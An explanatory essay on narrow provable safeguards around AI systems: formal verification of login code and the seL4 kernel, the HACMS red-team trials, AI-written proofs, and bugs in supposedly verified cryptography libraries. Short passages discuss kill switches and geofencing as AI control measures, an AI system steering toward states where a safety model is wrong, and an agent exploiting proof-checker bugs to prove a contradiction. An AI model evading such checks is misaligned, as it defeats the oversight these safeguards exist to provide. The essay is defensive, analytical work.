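# Narrow provable safeguards for AI: secure software, geofencing, kill switches and verified sensors

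## What a narrow guarantee is and where the idea comes from

A narrow provable safeguard is a program or device placed around an AI system, with one specific property that engineers have proved or hope to prove. The property might be that a login program admits nobody without valid credentials, or that a chip stops computing when its licence expires. The guarantee covers only that component, not what the AI will do, what it is trying to do or whether its answers are true. Interest in such narrow guarantees grew out of a much more ambitious project.

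### The ambitious programme

That project is Guaranteed Safe AI, which *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines as having three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world around it. A safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes, or at least a quantitative bound on the chance that it fails to. The approach is attractive because testing can miss failures. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation before its release, and users still found ways around its precautions within a day.

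Nobody yet has an adequate version of any of the three for a general AI system. For a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, the world model has to include people, because whether advice does harm depends on who receives it and what they do next. People also dispute edge cases of "harm", and a rough stand-in for it tends to stop matching actual harm once a capable system optimises for the stand-in. Verifying even simple properties of ordinary software was also very laborious when Dalrymple and colleagues wrote.

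AI systems have since become strong at finding proofs, but a proof still needs a model and a specification, and progress on those has been slower. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still presents verifiable world models as a vision for the next generation of agents. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) surveyed 163 works and warned that good predictions alone do not show that a world model is safe, because errors can also enter through its observations, its memory or the way a system acts on its output.

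### The narrower targets

The fallback predates the name Guaranteed Safe AI. In *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, Omohundro (2013) treated proofs about systems operating freely in the world as a long-term aim and proposed starting with systems in a severely restricted environment. The early proofs would establish that a system runs only on specified hardware, uses only specified resources, shuts down reliably in specified conditions, and limits its self-improvement so that these constraints stay in force.

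Ten years later, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They also pointed out that much useful work can start before anyone knows how to formalise a rule like "don't drive humanity extinct". They named computer security, blockchains, privacy and critical infrastructure as areas with easier and better-specified problems, and added a set of devices in an appendix of challenge problems. Dalrymple and colleagues took up several of these as "low-hanging fruit" and suggested that they may be feasible, and useful in their own right, even if the most ambitious proposals are not.

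| Safeguard | Tegmark and Omohundro | Dalrymple and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Login security | No access to a computer without valid credentials | Machines that nobody can log in to without correct credentials |
| Expiry date | "Mortal" AI: code that cannot run after a set date, on hardware with a trusted clock | Time-limited AI hardware |
| Geofence (a device may operate only inside, or only outside, a defined area) | Hardware with built-in location rules and a trusted GPS module | Geofenced AI hardware |
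| Throttle | Chips that need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens | A remote-operated throttle |
| Kill switch | Tokens that expire quickly, so that the issuer can stop every chip that depends on them | A remote kill switch |
| Least privilege | Each program or user gets only the access its task requires | Not on the list |
| Tamper detection | Proofs that sensors will detect every physically possible attack | Sensors that detect tampering and erase their private keys (zeroization) |
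| Valid sensors | Redundant sensors, checked against each other, with signed readings | Verified sensors and actuators |
| DNA synthesis | Synthesis machines that will not run without a proof of safety | Synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens |

"Low-hanging" fits some rows better than others. A login program is entirely digital, but a geofence depends on radio signals from outside the chip, and tamper detection depends on materials and electric fields. Omohundro had already noted in 2013 that engineers can constrain a purely computational system precisely, but a physical one only with some probability, because a stray cosmic ray can flip a bit of memory.

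Every row still requires a proof, but the narrow approach gives up the proof about the AI itself. For example, suppose engineers prove that a chip computes only inside a particular data centre. That theorem remains true even if an AI model on the chip writes malware there.

Safeguarded AI, an ambitious programme run by the British state research agency ARIA, has itself moved towards narrower guarantees. It set out in early 2024 to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, named a formally verified firewall as the leading candidate for a first demonstration. In May 2026 Ammann, in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, judged timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely and made cybersecurity the initial focus.

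### A door that opens only for a valid key

The field's vocabulary is easiest to learn from a small example, such as an electronic lock. A card reader scans a code, a program compares it with a stored list, and if the code matches, the program signals a motor to draw back the bolt. The owner wants the door to open only for a valid card.

A specification is a precise, machine-readable version of that wish. Here it might require that, in every possible run, the program sends the "open" signal only if the last code it received was on the list. This leaves out parts of the wish, since it doesn't cover the hinges or a visitor who slips in behind an employee. It also treats "valid" as meaning "on the list", so a dismissed employee's code still counts as valid if nobody deleted it.

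A proof is a chain of steps, each following from earlier ones by fixed rules, that ends in the specification. For the lock, the proof would use induction. The rule holds at the start, because the program has sent no signal. The proof then shows that no instruction can break the rule, because only one instruction sends the signal and the program reaches it only when the comparison has just succeeded. So the rule holds after any number of steps. The induction covers every card and every sequence of cards, whereas a test of ten thousand cards covers only those cards. Formal verification means producing such proofs and having a program, called a proof checker, check each step.

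The adversary model is the stated list of what an attacker can do. For this lock, for example, we might assume that attackers can present any card they have made themselves, as often as they like, but cannot copy an employee's card or use a drill. A burglar who does use a drill can get in even though the theorem is still true. Cryptographers know this problem well. Omohundro cites an attack in which one virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others) recovered a secret decryption key from its neighbour by watching traces in the processor's instruction cache. The formal separation between the two machines did not cover the cache.

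The trusted base is everything that has to work but that nobody has proved. For the lock, it includes the card reader, the motor, the processor, the stored list and the specification. It also includes the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described in his Turing Award lecture how a doctored compiler could insert a back door into Unix and also pass on the doctoring whenever it was used to build a new compiler from clean source code. Even with a correct proof about the source code, the compiled program would contain the back door.

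### Finding a proof and checking one

The proof checker is also part of the trusted base, and the scheme is attractive largely because a checker can be so small. A prover has to find a string of symbols that forms a valid proof, and with an alphabet of fifty symbols there are about 10^170 strings of length 100. A checker only has to test each step of a given string against the rules. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for the Metamath proof language that takes 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. The core checker of Lean, a widely used proof system, is about 5,000 lines of C++, according to *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026). The tools and libraries around it run to millions of lines, but a mistake in those is harmless if the core rejects the resulting bad proof.

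Search is also easier than the total number of possible proofs implies. With two choices per step, a proof of length 2n has 2^(2n) candidates. If the proof splits into two independent halves, a prover faces only about 2^n + 2^n. For n = 20, that is about two million candidates instead of a trillion.

So it does not matter who found the proof. An AI system that nobody trusts can write both the lock's program and its proof, provided people wrote and understood the checker and the specification. In 2023 this was mostly a hope about future AI. By November 2026 there was a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, and *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) used it to separate three questions that people tend to confuse: whether the statement follows from the axioms, whether the checking software works, and whether the formal statement means what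 its readers take it to mean. No checker can help with the third question. If "on the list" was the wrong reading of "valid", the lock's proof will still pass the checker.

Checkers do have bugs. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) reports that Lean's developers fixed a bug in the core checker that was found with the help of an OpenAI model, and later fixed three more found by AI adversarial testing. An OpenAI agent used one of these to build two ways of proving a contradiction. This is the worst failure a checker can have, because anything follows from a contradiction, including the safety of any lock. The paper suggests running the proof through an independent checker, proving the checker correct in a further theory, or keeping the checker small enough for people to inspect.

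The trusted base can also grow largely unnoticed. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a Lean option that accepts the results of compiled code. Using it means trusting the entire compiler as well as the core checker, and known compiler bugs have also produced contradictions.

### Code and hardware that demand a proof

If a proof is easy to check, it can be sent with the program. Necula and Lee's *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996) introduced proof-carrying code as a way for an operating system to accept a program from an untrusted source. The operating system publishes a safety policy. The sender writes a program, proves that it obeys the policy, and sends the program and proof together. The operating system then works out from the code exactly what must be proved and checks that the attached proof establishes it. After that, it can run the program any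 number of times without further checks.

A digital signature, by contrast, shows who vouches for the code, but trusted people also make mistakes. If an attacker alters the program or the proof, the check usually fails, and when it still succeeds, the altered program also obeys the policy.

Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) works through a hand-optimised assembly routine that adds up the integers in a list. The theorem behind the method guarantees only that the program will read no memory locations except those the policy permits, and that if it finishes, its result will have the required form. The proof uses an abstract model of the processor, so the physical processor must still be trusted.

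Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend proof-carrying code much further, to AI systems that carry proofs that they never lie and never invent bioweapons. Necula could define a permitted memory access with a few inference rules, but nobody has rules of that kind for a lie. Proof-carrying code is therefore established only for narrow guarantees.

Their counterpart for physical devices is provably compliant hardware, which acts only after checking that a formal rule is met. Such a processor would run only programs that come with an acceptable proof. To rely on such a device, an outsider also needs attestation, a statement signed by the device about its identity, software or state. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro listed developing a workable formal framework for this hardware as one of the problems still to solve.

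### "Never" and "eventually"

The lock's specification forbids something but doesn't require that the door ever open. This distinction goes back to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, and *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made it mathematically exact. The paper treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states σ, and a property P as a set of such sequences.

A property P is a safety property if every run that violates it does so at some identifiable point, after which nothing can undo the violation. Formally, if a run σ is not in P, then some finite prefix of σ has no continuation in P. "The door never opens without a valid key" is a safety property because once the door has opened without one, the violation has happened, whatever follows.

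P is a liveness property if every finite stretch has some continuation that is in P. An example is "After a valid card the door eventually opens." An hour's wait outside doesn't violate this property, because the door may still open. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The owner's full wish combines the two, since the door should open for valid cards (liveness) and for nothing else (safety).

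A system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, as the newsletter Computer Things points out. For example, a door welded shut never opens for an invalid card. Engineers use this principle when they make a device fail-closed, meaning that it stops when a check fails or a signal is missing. However, an attacker who cannot get in may still be able to keep everyone else out. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge this risk for hardware that disables itself under attack.

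Deadlines move a promise from one class to the other. "The chip eventually stops after its licence lapses" is a liveness property, and no finite observation could refute it. "The chip never computes more than sixty seconds after its licence lapses" is a safety property, which a chip still running at the sixty-first second has visibly violated. A usable kill switch needs the second wording, and with it a clock in the trusted base. There is a technical reason to prefer it as well. In 2000 Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, showed that a monitor which can only watch a program and halt it is able to enforce safety properties and nothing beyond them. (Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" more broadly, for the most important requirements of any kind.)

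### What a guarantee inherits from its model

A proof about the lock is a proof about a model of the lock. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for what this costs. Suppose the specification covers n steps, and at each step the model is wrong about the real world with probability at most ε. The chance that the model is right at the first step is at least 1 − ε. If it was right there, the chance that it is also right at the second is again at least 1 − ε, and so on. If the proof is valid relative to the model, the real system therefore meets its specification for all n steps with probability at least

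(1 − ε)^n.

With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this comes to about 37%, even though the proof is correct and the model is right 99.9% of the time at every step. The same model supports a guarantee of 99% over ten steps and about 90% over a hundred. To get 99% over a thousand steps, ε has to fall to roughly one in 100,000. The actual probability of keeping the rule may be higher, because a wrong model does not always lead to a broken rule, but the proof guarantees only these figures.

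One response, suggested by Dalrymple and colleagues, is to reduce n: an AI system could run for a limited period, then shut down or switch to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. The narrow approach mainly reduces ε, by choosing components whose models are small and well understood. For example, a model of how a processor executes a login program is far more accurate than any model of how people respond to a chatbot.

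The formula has a security weakness because it treats ε as a limit on random failures, while an attacker causes failures deliberately. Omohundro warned that a system with a motive to break its constraints would steer towards exactly those states in which the model is wrong about reality. The bound then holds only if ε covers the worst step the attacker can arrange, which may be far worse than the average one. For example, a card reader that misreads one card in a million in ordinary use has an ε of one in a million, but that figure no longer holds once somebody works out how to make such a card.

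## Software proved secure against break-ins

Tegmark and Omohundro favor computer security as a starting point because its goal is simple to state. They call it "quite easy" to write a formal specification that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. That is true for a small login program, but the resulting formula covers much less than the English sentence does.

### The login specification

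Suppose a login program keeps a table with one password, stored(u), for each user u. Somebody connects and types a name and a password. If the password matches the table, the program opens a session in which that person can run commands as u. (Real programs store a scrambled form of the password, but that makes no difference here.) Only two kinds of event matter:

- try(s, u, p): somebody on connection s enters the name u and the password p.
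- open(s, u): the program opens a session for u on connection s.

The specification is then:

For every run, connection s, user u and time t: if open(s, u) happens at t, then try(s, u, p) happened at some earlier time t′, with p = stored(u) at t′.

This is a safety property, and its proof is much the same induction as for the electronic lock. However, the formula is about calls to open, while the English sentence was about gaining access to a computer. Attackers can exploit the difference in several ways.

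An attacker can still break in with a stolen password, because the formula requires p = stored(u) but doesn't restrict who types p. A password that anybody could guess also satisfies it. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years, the code that was supposed to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. A formally verified launch console would have accepted that code too. Even a random eight-digit code has only 100 million possible values, so an attacker who can make a thousand guesses a second will find it within 28 hours without violating the formula.

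Account recovery is another way in, because it changes the table that logins are checked against. A credential for user u is valid if it equals stored(u), so anyone who can overwrite stored(u) decides which credential is valid. If an attacker persuades a help desk to reset a password, the attacker can then log in with valid credentials.

Attackers can also bypass the login program by going through other software on the same machine. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how two security researchers, Kohno and Savage, broke into a car through its CD player without using a password. They made a digital song that played normally on a PC but contained extra data. In the car, this data overflowed a buffer, running past the block of memory set aside for it, which let the researchers run their own code. Because the car's computers could all communicate with one another,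 the researchers could then replace the software on every one of them.

Finally, the program's timing can leak the password. If the program compares passwords letter by letter and stops at the first mismatch, it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first letter is right. An attacker can try all 26 letters in the first position, keep the one that takes longest to reject, and move on to the second. For a password of eight lower-case letters, this takes at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses, each of which satisfies the formula, instead of up to 26^8, or about 209 billion.

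A corrected specification has to add at least the following:

- **Access by any route.** If any instruction reads or changes u's data, it belongs to a session that the login program opened for u.
- **Control of the table.** Every change to stored(u) follows either a login by u or a recovery procedure that has its own specification.
- **A limit on guesses.** The program accepts at most k failed attempts per account per day. With k = 10, an attacker's daily chance against a random eight-digit code is one in ten million.
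- **Constant timing.** Take any two runs in which the attacker makes the same attempts and gets the same answers. The answers must arrive at the same times in both, whatever the stored passwords are.

The timing condition compares two runs, so nobody can tell from a single run whether a program violates it. It therefore falls outside Alpern and Schneider's scheme, in which a property is a set of individual runs.

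No addition to the formula can rule out a break-in with a stolen password, because the thief types exactly what the owner would type. The program could also require a physical key, but the adversary model must then include the assumption that the attacker doesn't have it. Fisher and colleagues list weak passwords, untrustworthy users, side channels (leaks such as timing) and faulty hardware among a designer's concerns, but say that their paper deals only with programming errors.

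### Proving a kernel correct

A guarantee against access by any route depends on the operating system's kernel, the part that runs with unlimited access to the hardware. A bug there can defeat every other protection on the machine. The best-known verified kernel, seL4, is a microkernel, which means it contains only the most basic functions, while device drivers and most other services run outside it as ordinary programs. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented what they believed to be the first proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel meets its specification.

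The team described the kernel at three levels of detail. The abstract specification, 4,900 lines in the language of the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, defines what each system call (a program's request to the kernel) does, but not how. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. To produce it, the team wrote a prototype in the programming language Haskell, which they could run on a simulated processor, and translated it automatically into Isabelle. For the third level, they rewrote the kernel by hand in 8,700 lines of C to make it fast, then read the code into Isabelle using a formal definition of what C programs mean.

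The proof shows that each level refines the one above it, meaning that it can do nothing the higher level doesn't allow. The higher level may leave choices open. For example, the abstract specification lets the scheduler pick any thread that is ready to run, while the C code picks a particular one. To prove refinement, the team defined a relation R that matches states of the two levels, so that an abstract list of threads corresponds to certain pointers in memory. They then proved the following for every kernel operation:

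If R(σ, s) holds and the lower level can move from s to s′, then the higher level can move from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds.

By induction, every run of the lower level that starts in a matching state has a counterpart at the higher level. The executable specification refines the abstract one and the C code refines the executable one, so the C code refines the abstract specification. The model of user programs lets them do anything within their own memory, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones. If the proof's assumptions hold, the theorem also implies that the kernel never crashes, never enters an infinite loop, and cannot be subverted by a malformed request.

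In the refinement from abstract to executable specification, 80% of the effort went into invariants, which are facts that must hold before and after every operation. Matching the steps was easier. The team proved more than 150 invariants. One is that if an object in the kernel refers to another, the kernel can trace the reference back from the second object to the first. The kernel relies on this to clean up every reference to an object it deletes.

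Every operation has to preserve every invariant, so a new feature can take much longer to verify than to write. A system call that combined several existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a week to verify. Interrupts, page tables and address spaces took several months to write, and then 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify.

The complete proof for seL4 came to 200,000 lines. Klein and colleagues spent 2.2 person-years on the kernel and about 20 on the proof, including 9 on general tools and libraries. They estimated that a second kernel of this kind would take 8 person-years in all, about twice the effort of an ordinary one. Student projects and a port to another processor had revealed 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and the verification found another 144. Most were typos or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the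 kernel or opened a security hole.

The 2009 proof assumed the correctness of the compiler, 600 lines of assembly code, 1,200 lines of start-up code, the management of the processor's caches, and the hardware. The team later extended the proof to the compiled binary on one family of ARM processors, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted on those processors. *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019), a set of slides on seL4, listed the start-up code, a simplified model of the caches, and timing leaks as work in progress.

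### Keeping programs apart

A kernel could follow its specification perfectly and still let one program read another's files, if the specification allowed it. So the seL4 researchers proved further theorems about isolation. In seL4, a program can act on an object only if it holds a capability, a token managed by the kernel that identifies the object and lists the permitted operations. Engineers summarise the capabilities in a policy that states which component may read from, write to or send messages to which others. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes three theorems about any suitable policy:

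- **Authority confinement:** no component ever gains more authority than the policy gives it, however the system develops.
- **Integrity:** no component can change data that the policy doesn't let it change, whatever requests it makes.
- **Confidentiality:** no component can learn anything about another without permission. This requires a more restrictive set-up, and the proof doesn't cover timing.

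These theorems supply much of what the login specification lacked. Suppose engineers put the login program and its password table in one compartment and a web server in another, with only a message channel between them. Even an attacker who takes complete control of the web server cannot overwrite stored(u), by the integrity theorem, or read the table, by the confidentiality theorem. The login program needs its own proof, because the policy has to give it access to the table. The attacker can also still measure how long the login program takes to answer over the message channel.

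### The HACMS aircraft

The best evidence of how well such theorems hold up against real attackers comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its researchers worked on several vehicles, including a small open-source quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots. They assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers would know everything about the design, including the source code, but would have no physical access.

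A red team of professional hackers first spent six weeks attacking the unmodified vehicles. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. They also got into the helicopter's computer system and from there into its flight-control computer, although Boeing's engineers had been confident, according to DARPA, that the helicopter was immune to cyberattack. The hackers could have crashed it or flown it anywhere.

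The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They wrote much of it in Ivory, a language designed to rule out memory errors like the buffer overflow in the car's CD player. They also proved that the aircraft drops every message that is malformed or not authenticated, which is essentially the login specification applied to a radio link. An aircraft that dropped every message would also meet this requirement, so they added a liveness property: the motor controller eventually acts on every valid message that reaches the aircraft. Jamming can still stop a message from arriving. Fisher and colleagues report that the red team, given another six weeks and again all the code and documents, could not break in.

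For the next round, the researchers added a weak point. They ran an ordinary Linux system, with unverified camera software, in its own compartment on top of seL4. They gave the red team root access (full administrator rights) to that system, as if an earlier attack had succeeded. After six weeks the red team had neither escaped from the compartment nor disrupted the flight of either aircraft. In one test they attacked from inside the quadcopter's software while it was flying and destroyed the camera application, but everything needed for flight kept working. In February 2017 rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the Little Bird's mission computer during a flight, and the safety pilot on board never touched the controls.

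Boeing engineers, who were not specialists in verification, did most of the work on the helicopter. They first moved the mission software into a virtual machine on seL4, which by itself added no security. Next they split the software into compartments with narrow channels between them. Then they replaced the most critical parts, such as communication and cryptography, with new components and left the camera software in Linux. After that, the worst an attacker in the camera's compartment could do was send false data to the mission manager, which checks what it receives.

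I would not call the aircraft as a whole proved secure, and neither did its builders.

 
The link between the theorems and the overall security argument remained informal, as *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges. The red team's own verdict, in Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), is also more guarded than that of the programme's managers. Draper credits the researchers with "an unprecedented level of security" against many important classes of attack, but also reports that vulnerabilities remained at the end. (A vulnerability isn't always enough to take control of a vehicle, so this doesn't contradict the six-week results.)

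One flaw the red team found by hand was a vulnerability to replay attacks, in which an attacker records a genuine message and sends it again. The replayed message still passes authentication, as a stolen password would, so a rule that drops unauthenticated messages doesn't stop it.

### What AI has done to the cost of proof

HACMS kept costs down by verifying only the parts that everything else depended on, but proof was still very expensive, according to figures collected by Fisher and colleagues.

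| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | 10,000 | 480,000 | 13 |
| CertiKOS, which runs virtual machines | 2,000 | 18,500 | 1 |
| RockSalt, which confines code in a browser | 100 | 10,000 | under 2 |
| SHA-256/HMAC cryptographic code | 407 | 14,400 | not given |

The seL4 proof had more than doubled in size since 2009. The 13 person-years exclude work on general tools. Experts in formal methods were also scarce; a 2006 study estimated that there were fewer than 5,000 worldwide.

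AI systems can now do part of this work. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested that year's models on vericoding, in which a person supplies a formal specification and an AI model writes both the program and the proof. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications for three systems: Dafny, Verus and Lean. Dafny and Verus pass most of the proof to an automated solver, and the programmer adds hints where it gets stuck. Dafny has its own programming language, while Verus works on Rust, a language popular for systems software. In Lean, the programmer constructs the proof using commands called tactics.

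One task asks for a function that adds two binary numbers, each stored as a list of digits. The specification requires that if both inputs contain only 0s and 1s, the output does too and represents their sum. The model fills in the function and the proof. A script rejects known ways of cheating, such as a command that makes Lean accept a statement without proof, and then the proof checker runs. If the check fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again. Most tasks allow five attempts.

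| System | Solved by at least one of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus/Rust | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

Dafny is easier partly because its integers can be as large as necessary. Rust's integers have a fixed size, so a proof in Verus must also show that every result fits. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that Lean scored lowest because the proofs in the models' training data were mostly mathematical, with few about programs.

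They also ran an older test of 782 Dafny programs, in which the code already exists and the model only has to complete the proof. In June 2024, one model succeeded on 68% of the programs. A little over a year later, the best single model reached 89%, and at least one of several models succeeded on 96%. The 89% is the fairer comparison with the earlier score because both are results for a single model.

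These were small programs, typically solvable in under 100 lines, and longer solutions failed more often. Models also did poorly on arithmetic with very large integers, which much of cryptography depends on. With ten attempts per task, the nine models together solved 48% of these problems in Dafny, 13% in Lean and 5% in Verus. Bursuc and colleagues also inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had badly translated ones. So in roughly a quarter of the successes, the model had correctly proved something other than what people intended.

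The test is more than a year old, and AI systems have since become much better at finding proofs, so the 27% for Lean probably understates what current systems can do. It is less clear how well they handle large bodies of code, because the benchmark consists mostly of single functions and doesn't test whether they can handle invariants that must hold across a whole kernel. Newer benchmarks come closer to testing this. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses Dalek Bench, in which a model completes or repairs Lean proofs inside an existing software project.

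### A verified messenger

The Beneficial AI Foundation, where many of the vericoding researchers work, is applying these methods to the encrypted messaging app Signal. Slides by Tegmark (2026) show work on several parts of the app, including SPQR and PQXDH. SPQR keeps renewing the encryption keys during a conversation in a way meant to withstand quantum computers. PQXDH is the procedure by which two phones first agree on a shared key, and the team has published a blueprint, or plan, for verifying it.

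Much of this code is well suited to proof, because mathematics already defines what it should do. SPQR includes functions that add and subtract in a finite field (a number system with finitely many elements), and the specification of such a function can be little more than the textbook definition. Other functions turn a polynomial into a string of bytes and back again. A natural specification for this pair is

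deserialize(serialize(f)) = f for every polynomial f.

The project uses two methods. For dalek, a cryptographic library, it puts Verus specifications and proofs next to the Rust code. For SPQR, it translates the code into Lean and writes specifications and proofs about the translation. The second method requires trusting the translator, because a mistake in the translation would leave a correct proof about the wrong program. Verus avoids the translation into Lean, but its users have to trust Verus and its solver.

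Neither method would cover everything that keeps a Signal account safe. Tegmark and Omohundro say that password resets and moving to a new device also need protection. They cite a 2022 break-in at Twilio, which handled phone verification for Signal. The break-in caused a security problem for 1,900 Signal users, and correct arithmetic in the encryption code would not have prevented it.

### Model weights and infrastructure

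Secure software matters for AI safety partly because a developer cannot recall a stolen AI model. A trained model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who copies the file can run the model on their own hardware, where the developer cannot monitor it, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Tegmark and Omohundro count malicious use among the paths to an AI disaster, so they see value in a guarantee that outsiders cannot break in to steal or exploit a powerful system.

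A thief only needs to read a model's weights to steal them, so the relevant proof is the one for confidentiality. Confidentiality is harder to guarantee than integrity, because seL4's proof of it requires a more restrictive configuration and still doesn't cover leaks through timing. Servers for AI models also run far more software than a helicopter's mission computer, and much of that software handles the weights directly.

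A simpler guarantee would rely on the large size of the weights file. If a small verified program controlled the only outgoing connection and let through at most 10 gigabytes a day, copying a terabyte of weights would take at least 100 days, even for an attacker who controlled every other program in the building. The limit would not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

Provably secure software would also not help once a developer has given a model's weights to other people. Tegmark and Omohundro recount that when Meta gave academic researchers access to a powerful language model, the weights leaked within a week. A perfect login program would have let those researchers in, because their credentials were valid.

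For infrastructure, the main concern is scale. HACMS concentrated on remote attacks because an attacker can launch them against many systems at once, over a wide area. Such attacks used to require rare skills, but Fisher and colleagues describe how criminals began to sell ready-made kits to people without those skills. One kit from 2010 combined ten known vulnerabilities. AI lowers the skill required much further, and AI-assisted attacks became more common in 2026. If engineers have proved that a program has no buffer overflows, an attacker can't find one, however fast AI makes the search, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. The proof doesn't protect against other kinds of attack, such as an AI system phoning the help desk to ask for a password reset.

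## How verified software has still failed

Companies have shipped formally verified software with serious bugs, and the proof checker rarely caused them. Sometimes the specification was wrong, or the bug was in code next to the verified part. Sometimes the proof relied on a false assumption about a compiler or processor. Sometimes the makers claimed more than they had proved.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems in which several computers work together to store data or answer requests. All three had machine-checked proofs, but the team found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers, and others gave clients wrong results. MIT's lecture notes, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, place the bugs at the boundary between verified and unverified code,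 in the specifications, and in the use of the verification tools. For example, a verified server still depends on an unverified operating system to send its packets.

One of the specification problems concerned repeated requests. If a client gets no answer, it resends the request, and the server has to recognise the duplicate or it might, for example, make the same payment twice. *DafnyCert* (2026) recounts that Fonseca's team disabled this protection with a small patch, and the system still passed verification.

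### Unverified code around a verified core

libcrux is an open-source library of cryptographic code in Rust. Its makers, the company Cryspen, called it "The Formally Verified Cryptography Library" in the documentation for Cryspen's *libcrux 0.0.3*, but also described it as a pre-release and asked people to get in touch before using it in production. (Cryspen spun off its cryptographic engineering as CE Labs in June 2026, so some later documents use that name.)

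In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that the libcrux library produced different keys and signatures from the same input on two kinds of computer. On processors without a certain instruction, it used unverified fallback code that passed the wrong arguments. According to GitLab's advisory *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025), this led to incorrect shared secrets and invalid signatures.

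In February 2026 the security firm Symbolic Software published four more flaws in Cryspen's libraries, and it later added a fifth. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) describes them:

- hpke-rs, which encrypts messages to a recipient's public key, skipped a check that its standard requires. An attacker could make the resulting keys predictable.
- hpke-rs also numbered messages with a 32-bit counter. After about 4.3 billion messages the counter went back to zero and reused numbers that must never repeat, which can expose the messages.
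- libcrux accepted a second version of every valid signature of one type. This can confuse systems that use signatures to spot duplicates.
- libcrux threw away five bits of randomness when it generated another type of key. The remaining 251 bits are still far too many to guess.
- libcrux-psq, part of a protocol meant to resist quantum computers, crashed on a single malformed message. The verified decryption routine returned an error correctly, but the unverified wrapper around it stopped the program.

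All five bugs were in unverified code. Symbolic Software called the gap between Cryspen's marketing and its product "verification theater" and argued that careful review and testing would have caught the bugs.

In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen that verified libraries need testing and review as much as any others. In Bhargavan's experience, bugs had repeatedly turned up in wrappers and platform-specific code, while large verified components had none. Bhargavan wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" of libcrux so far. Symbolic Software objected that the reply discussed only two of the known bugs and left out the most dangerous ones, which were in hpke-rs.

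A proof can also cover a different copy of the code from the one people run. BoringSSL, Google's cryptographic library, has a handwritten C routine for computing the extended GCD. Researchers ported the routine to a verified library and proved the port correct, but *GCD* (2026) points out that no formal link connects the port to the C code. If someone adds a bug to the C version, the proof will still pass.

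### Wrong specifications and unchecked proofs

On the same day as Bhargavan's reply, Symbolic Software announced three mistakes in the supposedly verified part of libcrux. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) traces two of them to the specification of ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key.

The simpler one is a rounding error. ML-KEM compresses numbers to d bits, and to decompress a compressed number x it computes 3329·x / 2^d, rounded to the nearest whole number. The usual way to round a division by N is to add N/2 before dividing and then drop the fraction, so the specification should have added 2^(d−1). Instead it added 1664, the right constant for the compression function just above it. For d = 1 and x = 0, the specification gave (0 + 1664)/2 = 832, when the correct answer is (0 + 1)/2, rounded down to 0.

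The other specification error was a missing encryption step, which made the formula add polynomials in two incompatible forms. The third mistake was a false lemma (a helper theorem) in a proof. According to the lemma, a function that produces 12-bit numbers (up to 4095) always produces numbers that fit in one bit.

In both specification cases the running code was right but disagreed with the specification, so an attempt to complete the proof would have failed. Symbolic Software found that the build settings made the checker accept the relevant modules without checking their proofs, and that no automated process in the repository switched full checking on. Yet Cryspen's status document listed the module with the false lemma as fully verified. Bhargavan had written that developers must reverify all the code before merging any change, which is hard to reconcile with those settings.

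Bhargavan's claim about the verified code may still be literally true, since none of these three mistakes made the program run incorrectly. But it is weaker than it sounds if nobody had finished checking the proofs.

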